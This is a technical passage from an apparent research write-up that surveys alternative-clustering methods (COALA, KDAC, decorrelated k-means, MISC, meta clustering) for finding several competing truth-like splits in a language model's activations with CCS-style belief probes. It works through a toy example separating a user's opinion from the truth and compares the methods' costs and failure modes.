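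Bae and Bailey compared COALA with repeated runs of k-means and with an information-theoretic method on four real data sets. COALA had the best combined score for quality and difference on all four. On one of them, k-means returned the same grouping each time. Raising $\omega$ from 0 to 1 generally increased quality and reduced the difference from the known grouping. The running time grows as $n^2\log n$ for $n$ points, which is practical for a few thousand questions.

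They suggest finding further groupings by adding the constraints from each new one. In the four-group example, after Alice's split and the true/false split are found, the constraints would only allow merging groups that differ on both splits. The third grouping would therefore be the by-product split on whether Alice is right.

### Information-theoretic methods

Other methods measure agreement by how much one grouping reveals about another. Gondek (2005), in *Non-Redundant Clustering*, calls two groupings information-orthogonal if they are statistically independent, so that knowing a point's old group says nothing about its new one. He warns that a strict requirement of this kind may leave only degenerate solutions. One of his methods therefore uses a reward:

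$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell+\gamma\,H(u\mid v)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how well the new grouping $u$ fits the data. The conditional entropy $H(u\mid v)$ is the uncertainty about a point's new group once we know its old group $v$. Since $H(u\mid v)=H(u)-I(u;v)$, the reward favours equal-sized groups as well as low mutual information with the old grouping.

The weight $\gamma$ is hard to choose, and Gondek presents the conditional information bottleneck partly as a way to avoid choosing it. The method selects a grouping with high $I(u;d\mid v)$, the information that the new grouping provides about the data $d$ beyond what the old grouping provides. If we use the contrast differences as the data in the four-group example, Alice's split scores 0 bits, the four splits that separate one group from the other three score 0.5, and the other two splits score 1. So no weight is needed to reject Alice's split.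 But the measure does not depend on distance, so any labelling that divides each of Alice's groups in half also scores 1 bit. It is better suited to documents, where each item is a distribution over words and a group of documents with similar vocabulary carries more information than a random group.

In *minCEntropy*, Vinh and Epps (2010) use conditional entropy to measure both how good a grouping is and how much it differs from earlier ones. They estimate the entropy from the distances between points, without assuming a particular distribution. Correa Guerrero notes that the user still has to choose the distance at which two points stop counting as similar. In *A Framework to Uncover Multiple Alternative Clusterings*, Dang and Bailey (2015) build a list in which each new grouping has to fit the data well and share little information with all the earlier ones.

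All these measures depend only on which points change groups. *A Clustering Comparison Measure Using Density Profiles*, by Bae, Bailey and Dong, introduces a measure that also depends on where the points lie. It divides each feature's range into bins and compares how many points each group has in each bin. Two groupings that differ from a third on the same number of points can therefore get different scores. This could help distinguish a split that disagrees with Alice only on borderline questions from one that disagrees on clear cases.

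### The penalty in the four-group example

A simple score for a new split is its between-group variance minus $\lambda$ times its mutual information, in bits, with Alice's split.

| Split | Quality | Shared with Alice's split | Score | Score at $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's answer | 9 | 1 bit | $9-\lambda$ | −1 |
| One group against three (four splits) | 3.42 | 0.31 bits | $3.42-0.31\lambda$ | 0.30 |
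| True answer | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Whether Alice is right | 0.25 | 0 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Truth overtakes the one-against-three splits at $\lambda=7.8$ and Alice's split at $\lambda=8$, so it wins for any larger value.

This comparison covers only the seven splits that keep each group together, but an algorithm that places questions individually has more options. For example, one labelling copies Alice on 91% of questions and gives the true answer on the other 9%, all of which she gets wrong. Its quality is 6.1, about a third below hers, but it shares only 0.56 bits with her split. At $\lambda=8.5$ it scores 1.3, which is higher than truth. Truth has the highest score of all labellings only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 9. With a smaller $\lambda$, the search returns an edited copy of Alice's answers.

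For the third split, the penalty has to cover both earlier ones, either by adding up the mutual information with each or by using the mutual information with both together. Gondek compares two similar options, one that lists the old groupings side by side and one that combines them into a single finer grouping. With the sum and $\lambda=10$, the next split is whether Alice is right, which shares no information with either earlier split alone. It shares a full bit with the two together, because her answer and the true answer determine whether she is right. With the joint penalty, every split scores less than zero and leaving all questions in one group scores exactly zero, so the search stops.

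The combined penalty keeps by-products off the list and indicates when to stop. But the result depends on the order in which the search finds the splits. If the split on whether Alice is right were more prominent than truth, the search would find it second, and the combined penalty would reject truth as a by-product of the other two.

### KDAC

Kernel Dimension Alternative Clustering (KDAC), a method by Niu, Dy and Jordan, searches for a grouping and a set of directions at the same time. Let $D$ be a matrix with one contrast difference per row, and let $W$ project the rows onto a few directions. The matrices $U$ and $V$ record the new and old groupings, with one column per group. In the description by Wu and colleagues, KDAC solves

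$$\max_{W,U}\;\operatorname{HSIC}(DW,U)-\lambda\operatorname{HSIC}(DW,V)\qquad\text{with } W^{\top}W=I,\;U^{\top}U=I$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures the dependence between two descriptions of the same $n$ points:

$$\operatorname{HSIC}(DW,U)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{Tr}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity of every two projected points,

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert W^{\top}(d_i-d_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

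while $L=UU^{\top}$ records which points share a group, and $H$ subtracts averages. HSIC is large when points in the same group are also close together in the projection. The objective therefore favours directions along which the new groups are tight and the old groups are mixed.

HSIC can also detect nonlinear dependence that remains after projection. Wu and colleagues give an example with 400 points in four dimensions. The points form a pair of interlocking curves in two of the dimensions and a pair of round clusters in the other two. The correlation between position and group is close to zero for the curves, but KDAC can recover the curves when given the round clusters as the known grouping.

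KDAC repeats three updates until the result stops changing:

1. It adds up each point's similarity to all the others and uses these totals to rescale $K$.
2. It keeps $W$ fixed and sets the columns of $U$ to the leading eigenvectors of the rescaled, centred similarity matrix. This is spectral clustering, a standard method that can find groups of any shape.
3. It keeps $U$ fixed and improves $W$.

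At the end, k-means on the rows of $U$ assigns each point to a group.

The third update takes nearly all the time, because the objective has many local optima and the columns of $W$ must stay at right angles. The original solver builds $W$ one column at a time by gradient descent. The Iterative Spectral Method (ISM) of Wu and colleagues replaces this with repeated eigenvector calculations. It forms the matrix

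$$\Phi(W)=\sum_{i,j}\frac{\gamma_{ij}}{\sigma^2}\,K_{ij}\,(d_i-d_j)(d_i-d_j)^{\top}$$

and takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the next $W$. The weight $\gamma_{ij}$ is higher for two points in the same new group and lower for two points in the same old group. Small eigenvalues thus belong to directions that bring new groups together and spread old groups out. ISM usually needs fewer than 10 rounds, compared with more than 200 for the original solver. An approximation that doesn't depend on $W$ supplies the starting point, so the method needs no random restarts.

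### What KDAC costs

The face test used 624 photographs, with the person's identity as the known grouping. The last column gives the normalised mutual information between the grouping each solver found and the person's pose, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Solver | Starting point | Time | Match with pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random | 46 hours | 0.46 |
| Original | ISM's | 28 hours | 0.56 |
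| General-purpose gradient method | Random | 109 seconds | 0.57 |
| General-purpose gradient method | ISM's | 8 seconds | 0.56 |
| ISM | ISM's | 1.5 seconds | 0.57 |

All the solvers worked on face images reduced to 20 features with PCA. The largest part of the computation in each ISM round grows as $n^2d^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For 1,000 questions with 4,096-dimensional activations, $n^2d^2$ is about 108,000 times as large as for the faces. If running times grew by the same factor, ISM would take 45 hours and the original solver more than 500 years.

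Wu, Miller and colleagues later found a way to write $\Phi$ as a short product of matrices (*Solving Interpretable Kernel Dimension Reduction*), so the main computation grows only as $n^2d$. In 4,096 dimensions, the slowest step is then finding the eigenvectors, which grows as $d^3$. Since $d^3$ is about 240 times smaller than $n^2d^2$, a run might take minutes instead of days.

A researcher might still want to reduce the dimensions first. Most of the directions that fit arbitrary labellings have little variance, so a wide kernel ignores them, but a narrow one would treat tiny differences along them as meaningful. PCA removes these directions, but it could also remove any that track truth.

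### A CCS loss with a decorrelation penalty

Burns suggested searching for a second, uncorrelated probe but didn't give a loss for it. A natural one is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta,b)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{k}\operatorname{corr}\bigl(\tilde p,\tilde p^{(k)}\bigr)^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the CCS loss for question $i$, $\tilde p$ is the list of the new probe's averaged predictions, and $\tilde p^{(k)}$ is the same list for the $k$-th earlier probe, which stays fixed. Squaring the correlation makes the penalty independent of polarity, so a probe can't escape it by reversing its answers. Correlation is also safer than covariance, which a probe could reduce just by moving all its predictions closer to 0.5. Lee and colleagues use a related penalty to train classifiers that disagree, though they start from labelled examples.

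In the four-group example, a probe of length 2 has a CCS loss of 0.002 along Alice's direction and 0.072 along the truth direction. If the list already contains Alice's split, the penalty adds $\lambda$ to the loss along her direction and nothing to the loss along the truth direction, so the truth direction has the lower total loss if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.07. Longer training lowers this threshold, because the CCS loss along the truth direction can approach zero while a copy of Alice's probe always gets the full penalty. A probe that ignores its input can reach a CCS loss of 0.2 on any dataset, so with $\lambda$ above 0.2 a copy of an earlier probe has a higher total loss than a probe that ignores its input.

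Overfitting is again a danger. With 1,000 questions in 4,096 dimensions, a probe could learn to give the opposite of Alice's opinion on half the training questions. Its correlation with the earlier probe would then be zero on the training set, but it would still follow Alice's opinion on new questions. The researcher therefore needs to check both the loss and the correlation on held-out questions.

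Nobody appears to have published a test of this loss on a language model. The closest experiment is recursive CCS, which requires each new probe to have a new direction rather than give new answers. COALA, the information-theoretic methods and KDAC also seem to be untested on contrast differences. Training a second CCS probe with the penalty would take little compute, and comparing its answers with those of the 20 recursive CCS probes would help show whether those probes are duplicates.

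### Setting the weight without labels

In the score that combines variance with bits, the right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubled, the variances would quadruple, and truth would overtake Alice's split at $\lambda = 32$ instead of $\lambda = 8$. A researcher could first divide the activations by their overall spread, but the threshold would still depend on how prominent Alice's opinion is compared with truth, which nobody knows in advance.

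Wu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ and the kernel width by trying many values and keeping the combination with the highest clustering quality, subject to a condition from their convergence proof. This method needs no labels, but the quality score can mislead. On a set of university web pages, the general-purpose solver reached a quality of 3.3 by putting almost all the pages in one cluster. ISM's solution had a quality of 0.29 but was much closer to the alternative labels.

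Another option is to limit agreement with earlier splits rather than penalise it. Bach (2023) does this in *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection* for a related problem, choosing several different sets of input features for a prediction model. He maximises quality subject to a minimum difference from earlier sets. For users who don't know what minimum to require, Bach suggests a binary search that relaxes the requirement when quality is too low and tightens it when quality is acceptable. If the requirement is too strict, there may be no valid alternative.

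A limit in bits doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, and the held-out CCS loss could serve as the measure of quality. But where quality rises with agreement, a search tends to find a split that agrees with earlier ones as much as the limit allows. In the four-group example, a limit of 0.2 bits excludes Alice's split and the one-against-three splits. It still allows a labelling that matches Alice on 76% of questions and truth on 74%, and this labelling has a quality of 2.6, compared with 1 for truth. A limit therefore works best with a restriction on the labellings, such as requiring a clear gap between the two sides.

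Since the aim is a list, a researcher could run the search with many values of $\lambda$ and keep the splits that stay the same over a wide range. In the noise-free example, the edited copies of Alice's answers change continuously with $\lambda$, but the true/false split stays fixed once $\lambda$ reaches about 9. The difference would be less sharp in real data, but a split with a clear gap should still change less than a blend of two others.

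### When truth is correlated with the earlier split

The penalty treats agreement with an earlier split as a bad sign, which is wrong if that split is often right. Suppose again that Alice is right on 80% of questions and that the contrast differences are $(3a,\,t)$. Splitting by truth now also partly splits by Alice's answer, which raises the truth split's quality to 4.24. But the two splits share 0.28 bits of information, so the truth split's score is $4.24-0.28\lambda$.

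Among all labellings with sides of equal size, truth has the highest score only if $\lambda$ is between 8.8 and 12.8. Below that range, the highest-scoring labelling gives Alice's answer to some questions she gets wrong. Above that range, it reverses her answers to some questions she gets right, because that lowers the agreement. At $\lambda=14$ the highest-scoring labelling is wrong on 7.5% of questions, and its error rate approaches 30% as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

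A split into equal halves that is unrelated to Alice's answers matches them on 50% of questions, while truth matches them on 80%, so the split must differ from truth on at least 30%. If she were right 90% of the time, the minimum would be 40%. Gondek's strict form of independence therefore leads to more error here than projecting out the difference between Alice's group means, which gave an error of 17%.

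KDAC can do better, because it penalises the dependence of the new direction on the old grouping, not the agreement between the two groupings. This is easiest to see with a linear kernel, which measures similarity by the product of two points' positions. Write the contrast difference as $af+tg$, where $f$ and $g$ are the vectors for Alice's opinion and truth, and let $\rho$ be the average of $at$, here 0.6. For a single direction $w$ and the true/false grouping, the objective is proportional to

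$$\bigl(w^{\top}(g+\rho f)\bigr)^2-\lambda\bigl(w^{\top}(f+\rho g)\bigr)^2$$

At $\lambda=1$ the cross terms cancel, leaving

$$(1-\rho^2)\left[(w^{\top}g)^2-(w^{\top}f)^2\right]$$

The correlation now affects only the size of the objective. Since $f$ and $g$ are at right angles in the example, the best direction is $g$, however often Alice is right. Her split scores zero, so the truth split scores higher.

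Larger penalty weights bring back the damage from projection. For the next table, we ignored noise when finding each direction, then measured the error on questions with noise of 0.5 in each coordinate.

| $\lambda$ | Best direction, proportional to | Error on truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2.3% |
| 2 | (−0.12, 1) | 8% |
| 10 | (−0.19, 1) | 15% |
| No limit | (−0.2, 1) | 17% |

This makes $\lambda=1$ a sensible first choice with a linear kernel, and choosing it requires no labels because both terms have the same units. With KDAC's usual Gaussian kernel, the cancellation would not be exact. Setting $\lambda=1$ also doesn't help if the model stores the two features along directions that aren't at right angles. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, the best direction at $\lambda=1$ is still almost perpendicular to Alice's. It reduces the separation between true and false by 11%, nearly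 as much as the 13% reduction from projection.

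## Searching several subspaces or many starting points at once

Removing directions and penalising agreement both build the list one split at a time, so a mistake in an early split can spoil the later ones. Suppose Alice's opinion and truth were equally prominent, with contrast differences of $(3a,\,3t)$. PCA might then return the diagonal between them. The half of the questions Alice gets right lie far out along this diagonal, but the half she gets wrong lie at its midpoint, where noise decides their group. The resulting split matches both truth and Alice on 75% of questions. Removing this diagonal leaves only the other one, which has the same problem with the questions Alice gets right. The search then has no directions left, and neither truth nor Alice's opinion is on the list.

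A simultaneous search looks for several splits together, so it can compare whole sets of them. Here the two diagonal splits have a combined k-means error of 27 per question, while the splits by Alice's answer and by truth have a combined error of 18, so the search would choose the second pair. Sequential k-means would also avoid the diagonal splits, because it minimizes the spread within each group, but it can make other mistakes.

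*Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports results on 288 photographs of four objects, which can be grouped by shape (two boxes and two balls) or by colour (two green and two red). COALA and two other sequential methods began with a grouping that scored an F1 of 0.665 on both shape and colour, where 1 is a perfect match. Separating one object from the other three gives the same score. COALA's second grouping matched colour perfectly but was unrelated to shape, and the other two methods didn't recover shape either. A third round might have found shape, but the first grouping would still have been meaningless.

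*Generating a Diverse Set of High-Quality Clusterings* (Phillips, Raman and Venkatasubramanian, 2011) adds that the quality of successive groupings falls quickly in sequential methods, and that most simultaneous methods produce only two groupings.

### Three meanings of subspace clustering

Many simultaneous methods go by the name "subspace clustering", which also refers to two other problems.

In data mining, "subspace clustering" often means finding clusters that are visible only in some of the features, which here are activation coordinates. *Discovering Multiple Clustering Solutions*, by Müller, Günnemann and colleagues, describes methods that give each cluster its own set of relevant features. Clusters found this way can overlap, so they don't necessarily divide the questions in two. The search space is also enormous, because 4,096 coordinates have about $10^{1233}$ possible subsets.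 Language models usually spread a concept over many coordinates, so choosing a subset of them is unlikely to isolate truth.

The term can also refer to working out which line or plane each point belongs to when the data lie on several. Methods for this task return one grouping. Even *Diversity-induced Multi-view Subspace Clustering* does so, although it combines several descriptions of the same data. In the four-group example, if we keep only the first two coordinates, the questions Alice gets right lie on one line through the origin and those she gets wrong lie on another. Such a method would therefore return the by-product split on whether Alice is right.

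To list competing splits, a method must group all the questions in several different ways, with each grouping visible in its own subspace. For example, Alice's opinion and truth split the questions along separate axes. Spectral views and MISC, described below, search for such subspaces. Decorrelated k-means also finds several groupings at once, but it measures distances in all the dimensions.

### Decorrelated k-means

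Jain, Meka and Dhillon (2008), in *Simultaneous Unsupervised Learning of Disparate Clusterings*, look for two groupings that are each tight and have little correlation with each other. Let $A_i$ be the groups of one grouping, with averages $\alpha_i$, and $B_j$ the groups of the other, with averages $\beta_j$. Each group also has a representative point, $\mu_i$ or $\nu_j$, from which the method measures distances. The objective is

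$$\min\;\sum_i\sum_{d\in A_i}\lVert d-\mu_i\rVert^2+\sum_j\sum_{d\in B_j}\lVert d-\nu_j\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\left[(\beta_j^{\top}\mu_i)^2+(\alpha_i^{\top}\nu_j)^2\right]$$

The first two sums are ordinary k-means errors. The last is zero when the representatives of each grouping are at right angles to the averages of the other. The algorithm assigns every point to its nearest representative in each grouping, updates the representatives, and repeats. If the averages stay fixed during an update, the best representative is

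$$\mu_i=\Bigl(I+\frac{\lambda}{|A_i|}\sum_j\beta_j\beta_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}\alpha_i$$

which is the group's average, shortened along the directions that the other grouping uses.

In the four-group example, two copies of Alice's split have the lowest k-means error, 2.5 per question, but the penalty raises their total as $\lambda$ grows. Alice's split and the true/false split have averages at right angles, so their total stays at 10.5. With 1,000 questions, these two have the lowest total of any pair of the seven splits once $\lambda$ exceeds about 22. When Alice is right on 80% of questions, a strong penalty forces the second pair of representatives to be at right angles to Alice's group averages. This is the same condition that projection imposed, and the error on truth is again about 17%.

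Hossain, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *How to “Alternatize” a Clustering Algorithm*, compare several methods on 324 portraits of three people in three poses.

| Method | Accuracy on person | Accuracy on pose |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 65% | 55% |
| COALA | 63% | 72% |
| Sum of mixtures | 69% | 72% |
| Decorrelated k-means | 84% | 78% |
| Hossain and colleagues' method | 93% | 79% |

Jain and colleagues' other approach, the sum of mixtures, treats each data point as the sum of one contribution from each grouping, plus noise. This exactly describes the first two coordinates of the four-group example, where each contrast difference is the sum of Alice's contribution and the contribution from truth. But the method did worse than decorrelated k-means on the portraits.

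Hossain and colleagues search for two groupings of the same points without choosing a penalty weight. They count the points shared by each pair of groups, one from each grouping, and move the group centres to make these counts as even as possible. Each point always belongs to its nearest centre, which is meant to keep the groups compact. This safeguard would be weak for belief probes, because with more dimensions than questions, nearest-centre groups can reproduce almost any labelling. Almost any two unrelated, balanced labellings would therefore give even counts, and the result would depend mostly on the starting centres, which come from k-means.

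### Spectral views

Niu, Dy and Jordan (2010), in *Multiple Non-Redundant Spectral Clustering Views*, learn a separate subspace for each grouping. For grouping $q$, the matrix $W_q$ projects the contrast differences $D$ onto a few directions, $S_q$ contains the rescaled similarities of the projected points, and $U_q$ records the groups in relaxed form. The method solves

$$\max_{U_q,\,W_q}\;\sum_q\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(U_q^{\top}S_qU_q\bigr)-\lambda\sum_{q\ne r}\operatorname{HSIC}(DW_q,\,DW_r)$$

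where the columns of each $U_q$ and $W_q$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The first sum rewards tight groups of any shape. The second penalises statistical dependence between the subspaces, whereas KDAC penalises dependence on a known grouping.

The method gets its starting point by measuring the dependence between each pair of input features and sorting the features into one set per grouping. Like KDAC, it then alternates between computing each $U_q$ from the leading eigenvectors of $S_q$ and improving every $W_q$ by gradient steps, and finishes with k-means.

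One of their tests is closer to belief probing than the usual tests on photographs are. It used 280 sound recordings, each containing a motor, a fan, a pump or some mixture of these, so there were three yes/no splits of the same data. Each recording had 1,000 features, so there were more features than recordings. The table shows the normalised mutual information between each true split and the best-matching split a method found.

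| Method | Motor | Fan | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral views | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Decorrelated k-means | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Orthogonal clustering | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| k-means | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The researchers gave every method the correct number of groupings, which someone without labels wouldn't know. They didn't need labels to set $\lambda$ or the kernel width, because they chose $\lambda$ so that the two parts of the objective had similar sizes and chose the kernel width from the gaps between eigenvalues.

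A simultaneous search can also do less damage when two features are correlated. With a linear kernel and one direction per grouping, the penalty is zero whenever the scores along the two directions are uncorrelated. If Alice is right on 80% of questions, the truth axis, $(0, 1)$, and a tilted direction for Alice, $(1, -1.44)$, meet this condition. This pair gives errors of 2.3% on truth and 3% on Alice's answer, compared with 19% on truth after removing the first principal component. But scores along the two principal components are also uncorrelated, so the penalty is zero for both pairs and the choice depends on which has tighter groups.

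A language model with 4,096-dimensional activations has about 8.4 million pairs of coordinates to compare, and sorting the coordinates into separate sets makes little sense if Alice's opinion and truth are both represented across all of them. Running PCA first and treating the components as features would reduce both problems.

### MISC

Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings (MISC), by Wang and colleagues, finds the subspaces before clustering. It uses independent component analysis (ICA), which treats the data as a mixture of hidden sources and looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In the example with contrast differences of $(3a,\,3t)$, the scores along the two diagonals are uncorrelated but not independent, since a question far out along one diagonal is always at the midpoint of the other. ICA would therefore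 return the axes for Alice's opinion and truth instead of the diagonals that PCA can return.

A grouping may need more than one direction, so MISC next merges components that depend on each other. For two sets of components $S_i$ and $S_j$, it calculates

$$C(S_i,S_j)=H(S_i\cup S_j)-H(S_i)-H(S_j)$$

where $H$ is the number of bits needed to describe the data in those components. A negative value means that describing them together saves bits. MISC repeatedly merges the pair with the lowest value until no merger saves bits, then goes back over the sequence and keeps the stage with the shortest total description. This determines how many subspaces there are. Within each subspace, another procedure chooses the number of groups, and a form of matrix factorisation assigns the points to groups while encouraging neighbours to share one. A belief probe could fix the number of groups at two.

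Wang and colleagues compared MISC with ten other methods. The table gives the best F1 for each of five of these eleven methods on the photographs of four objects. A grouping unrelated to the correct one scores about 0.5 on these photographs.

| Method | Search | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISC | Simultaneous | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Decorrelated k-means | Simultaneous | 0.825 | 0.799 |
| Spectral views | Simultaneous | 0.688 | 0.729 |
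| Orthogonal clustering | Sequential | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| COALA | Sequential | 0.665 | 1.000 |

Searching at once isn't enough by itself, since spectral views did no better than orthogonal clustering here. MISC also did less well on photographs of faces, with F1 scores of 0.654 for identity and 0.446 for pose, compared with 0.846 and 0.612 for another method.

ICA is attractive for belief probes mainly because it normally begins by rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance. Prominence then no longer matters, so in the four-group example Alice's opinion would have no advantage over truth. However, the split on whether Alice is right would be just as prominent, and comparing components in pairs would not reveal that it is a by-product of the other two.

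Rescaling also makes directions that contain only noise as prominent as the rest, so a researcher would need to discard most dimensions first. For the photographs, Wang and colleagues kept the 49 principal components that accounted for just over 90% of the variance. The same rule would keep truth in the four-group example and drop the by-product, but it could lose a truth direction that accounts for 1% of the variance. Using fewer dimensions also reduces computation. By Wang and colleagues' running-time formula, 1,000 questions need about $9\times10^{13}$ basic operations in 4,096 dimensions and $3\times10^9$ in 50.

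ICA assumes that the features are independent. If Alice is right on 80% of questions, her opinion is correlated with the truth, and ICA may return directions that mix the two.

*Multiple co-clustering based on nonparametric mixture models with heterogeneous marginal distributions* (Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that infers the number of groupings with less computation. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of points times the number of features, provided the numbers of groupings and groups stay fixed. The method assigns each feature to exactly one grouping, so it too would need PCA or ICA first. More recent methods replace the linear projections with neural networks, which can find more complicated groupings but also make it easier to fit arbitrary ones. No published work seems to have tested any of these simultaneous methods on a language model's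 contrast differences.

### Many random starts

Meta clustering, which Caruana and colleagues introduced in 2006, is an alternative that takes less compute. As Niu and colleagues describe it, the method runs an ordinary search many times with different starting points or feature weights, then uses the Rand index to group similar results. It doesn't ensure that the results differ, so many may be redundant. On the photographs of four objects, its best F1 was 0.783 for shape and 0.636 for colour.

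This method works well on the four-group example if there is no noise. Suppose k-means starts with two questions from different groups as its centres. If Alice answers them differently, as she does for four of the six pairs of groups, k-means returns her split. If she gives both the same answer, it returns the true/false split. So a third of the runs return the true/false split, although k-means ranks it sixth out of seven. No run returns a one-against-three split, because one of the three groups would always be closer to the single group's centre and would change sides.

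Noise can remove this advantage. If the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation above about 0.42, k-means no longer settles on the true/false split. Even if k-means starts at that split, small tilts towards Alice's axis grow with each round until it returns her split.

Phillips and colleagues generate groupings and choose among them in separate steps. They argue that a search may miss good groupings if it avoids those close to ones it has already found. Their sampler visits the points in random order and reassigns each to a group with a probability proportional to the quality of the resulting grouping. In their experiments, they discarded the first 1,000 groupings and kept the next 4,000. They then selected ten representatives by repeatedly adding the grouping furthest from those already chosen.

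The data sets in these experiments had at most 150 points, and the sampler would need changes to work for 1,000 questions. In the four-group example, moving one question to the wrong side of Alice's split lowers the between-group variance by only 0.4%. If the sampler uses that variance as its measure of quality, it would keep the question on the correct side with a probability of only 50.1%. After one pass through the questions, the labels would be almost random. Raising the quality to a high power would make the sampler favor good splits more strongly.

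Ten representatives may also be too few. For one data set of 150 flowers, about three-quarters of the groupings were far from their nearest representative. Phillips and colleagues take this as a sign of diversity, but it also means the ten representatives missed most of the variety in the sample.

### Grouping CCS probes instead of discarding them

For belief probes, random CCS starts can replace the sampler. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS probes trained on the same film reviews could split them by sentiment or by the added word, depending only on the starting weights. Burns and colleagues kept only the probe with the lowest loss out of every ten, which tends to discard probes that would add new splits to the list. A researcher could instead keep them all, compare their answers on held-out questions, and group the probes that agree. No published study seems to have done this.

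In the four-group example, about one random start in five leads CCS to truth, so ten starts would all miss it 11% of the time, and twenty would all miss it 1% of the time. The odds get much worse with more competing features. Suppose ten independent features each have three times truth's amplitude, as Alice's opinion does. Training can end at truth only if truth contributes more to the probe's initial scores than any of the ten. That happens in roughly one start in 3,000, so a 95% chance of finding truth would require about 9,000 starts. Starting CCS along each of the leading principal components would often be more efficient. In the four-group example, the second component is the truth axis.

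The number of probes in each group shows how easily training reaches that split. It doesn't show which split tracks truth, because most starts in the example lead to Alice's opinion.

Burns and colleagues also used random starts in bimodal salience search, their method for finding two-peaked directions, where the spread within each side is small compared with the total. For contrast differences $d$, it minimises

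$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta^{\top}d\mid\theta^{\top}d<0)+\operatorname{Var}(\theta^{\top}d\mid\theta^{\top}d\ge0)}{\operatorname{Var}(\theta^{\top}d)}$$

The search starts from a random direction of length 1 and takes 20 rounds of gradient steps, resetting the length to 1 after each round. It does this from 20 starting directions and keeps only the resulting direction with the lowest loss.

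In the four-group example, with noise of 0.5 in each coordinate, the loss is as follows.

| Direction | Loss |
|---|---|
| Alice's opinion | 0.05 |
| Truth | 0.37 |
| Whether Alice is right | 0.64 |
| Noise only | 0.73 |

Keeping the result with the lowest loss again returns Alice's opinion. But truth is a local minimum, so a search that starts close enough to it will stay there, whereas k-means with the same noise will not. Truth remains a local minimum however prominent Alice's opinion becomes, because rescaling a direction doesn't change the loss, but fewer starts then lead to it. The starts the method already makes would therefore produce a better list than k-means starts would.

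On T0, a model trained on many question-answering tasks, bimodal salience search reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for PCA. This shows that a direction along which activations form two peaks can differ from the most prominent direction. The difference in accuracy may be unusually large because T0 had been trained on nine of the ten test datasets. Bimodal salience search needs held-out questions, as does a filter that requires a clear gap.

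### Comparing the approaches

The costs in this table are for 1,000 questions in 4,096 dimensions.

| Approach | Settings needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing directions | When to stop | One calculation for PCA, or one training run per split for CCS | Duplicates of an earlier split, or damage to truth when features are correlated |
| Penalising agreement | Penalty weight and when to stop, plus a kernel width for KDAC | One training run per split for CCS, perhaps minutes for KDAC | Edited copies of an earlier split |
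| Simultaneous search | Usually the number of splits and a penalty weight | Low for decorrelated k-means, high for MISC without PCA | Blends of features, or a poor local optimum |
| Many random starts | Number of starts and a cut-off for duplicates | One training run per start | Missing a split that few starts reach |

A CCS run with 1,000 passes through the data takes about 8 billion multiplications to compute its scores. The 9,000 starts in the ten-feature example would therefore need about as many operations as MISC without PCA, while a few dozen starts would take little compute.

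When we search for all the splits simultaneously, the results don't depend on the order in which splits are found, but a wrong setting can affect every split. Asking for too few splits may force the method to blend features, and asking for too many can produce by-products. In the four-group example, decorrelated k-means with a strong penalty returns truth and Alice's opinion if we ask for two splits, and adds whether Alice is right if we ask for three.

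A researcher could therefore first run CCS from a few dozen starting points and group the resulting probes by their answers. The number of groups would suggest how many splits to request from a method that finds several at once. The average contrast difference on each side of a split could serve as a starting centre for that method.

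## Checking the list for duplicates, artefacts and gaps

Combining several of these methods might produce twenty or thirty candidate splits. Some will duplicate others, some will be by-products or accidents of the prompt, and the list may be missing splits that the model represents. Researchers have tried several of the checks below on single probes, but no published study seems to have applied them to a whole list.

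### Merging splits that agree

The easiest check for duplicates is to compare every pair of splits on held-out questions, using a measure such as the adjusted Rand index, and merge those that agree on nearly all of them. This can merge too much when two splits are linked only through a third. Suppose Alice is right on 80% of questions, and the list contains her split, the truth split and a blend that agrees with each of them on 90%. With a cut-off of 90% agreement, the blend links the other two, and merging all three would lose the difference between Alice and the truth. Requiring every pair in a group to meet the cut-off prevents this.

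Combining the members of a group gives a better candidate than picking one of them. If three probes each read a feature with 90% accuracy and make unrelated errors, a majority vote is right on 97% of questions. The probes need the same polarity before they vote. Canavan and colleagues match polarities without labels when they build ensembles of 128 or 256 probes. They add one probe at a time and reverse it if it agrees with the current ensemble on half of the questions or fewer. Their ensembles include every probe, so one score can mix several features. Voting only within groups would keep the features separate.

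### Finding combinations of other splits

The exclusive-or of two yes/no features is true when exactly one of them is true. In the four-group example, the exclusive-or of "Alice says yes" and "the answer is yes" separates the cases where Alice is right from those where she is wrong. This split is a by-product of the other two, but it passes any test that compares splits two at a time.

Larger sets of features have many more combinations. Twenty independent features have $2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$ non-empty subsets, and each subset defines a split by exclusive-or, which is true when an odd number of the subset's features are true. Twenty of these splits are the original features. Any two splits are unrelated, so a pairwise penalty would not exclude any of them.

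To find splits that combine two features, a researcher can write each split's answers as +1 and −1, multiply the answers of two splits question by question, and compare the result with every other split. Twenty splits give 1,140 sets of three to check. Noise weakens the match, so this check needs a lower cut-off than merging does. If three probes are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors, the product of two agrees with the third on only 76% of questions. That is still clear evidence, because on 1,000 questions, unrelated splits into equal halves agree on 50%, give or take about 1.6 points.

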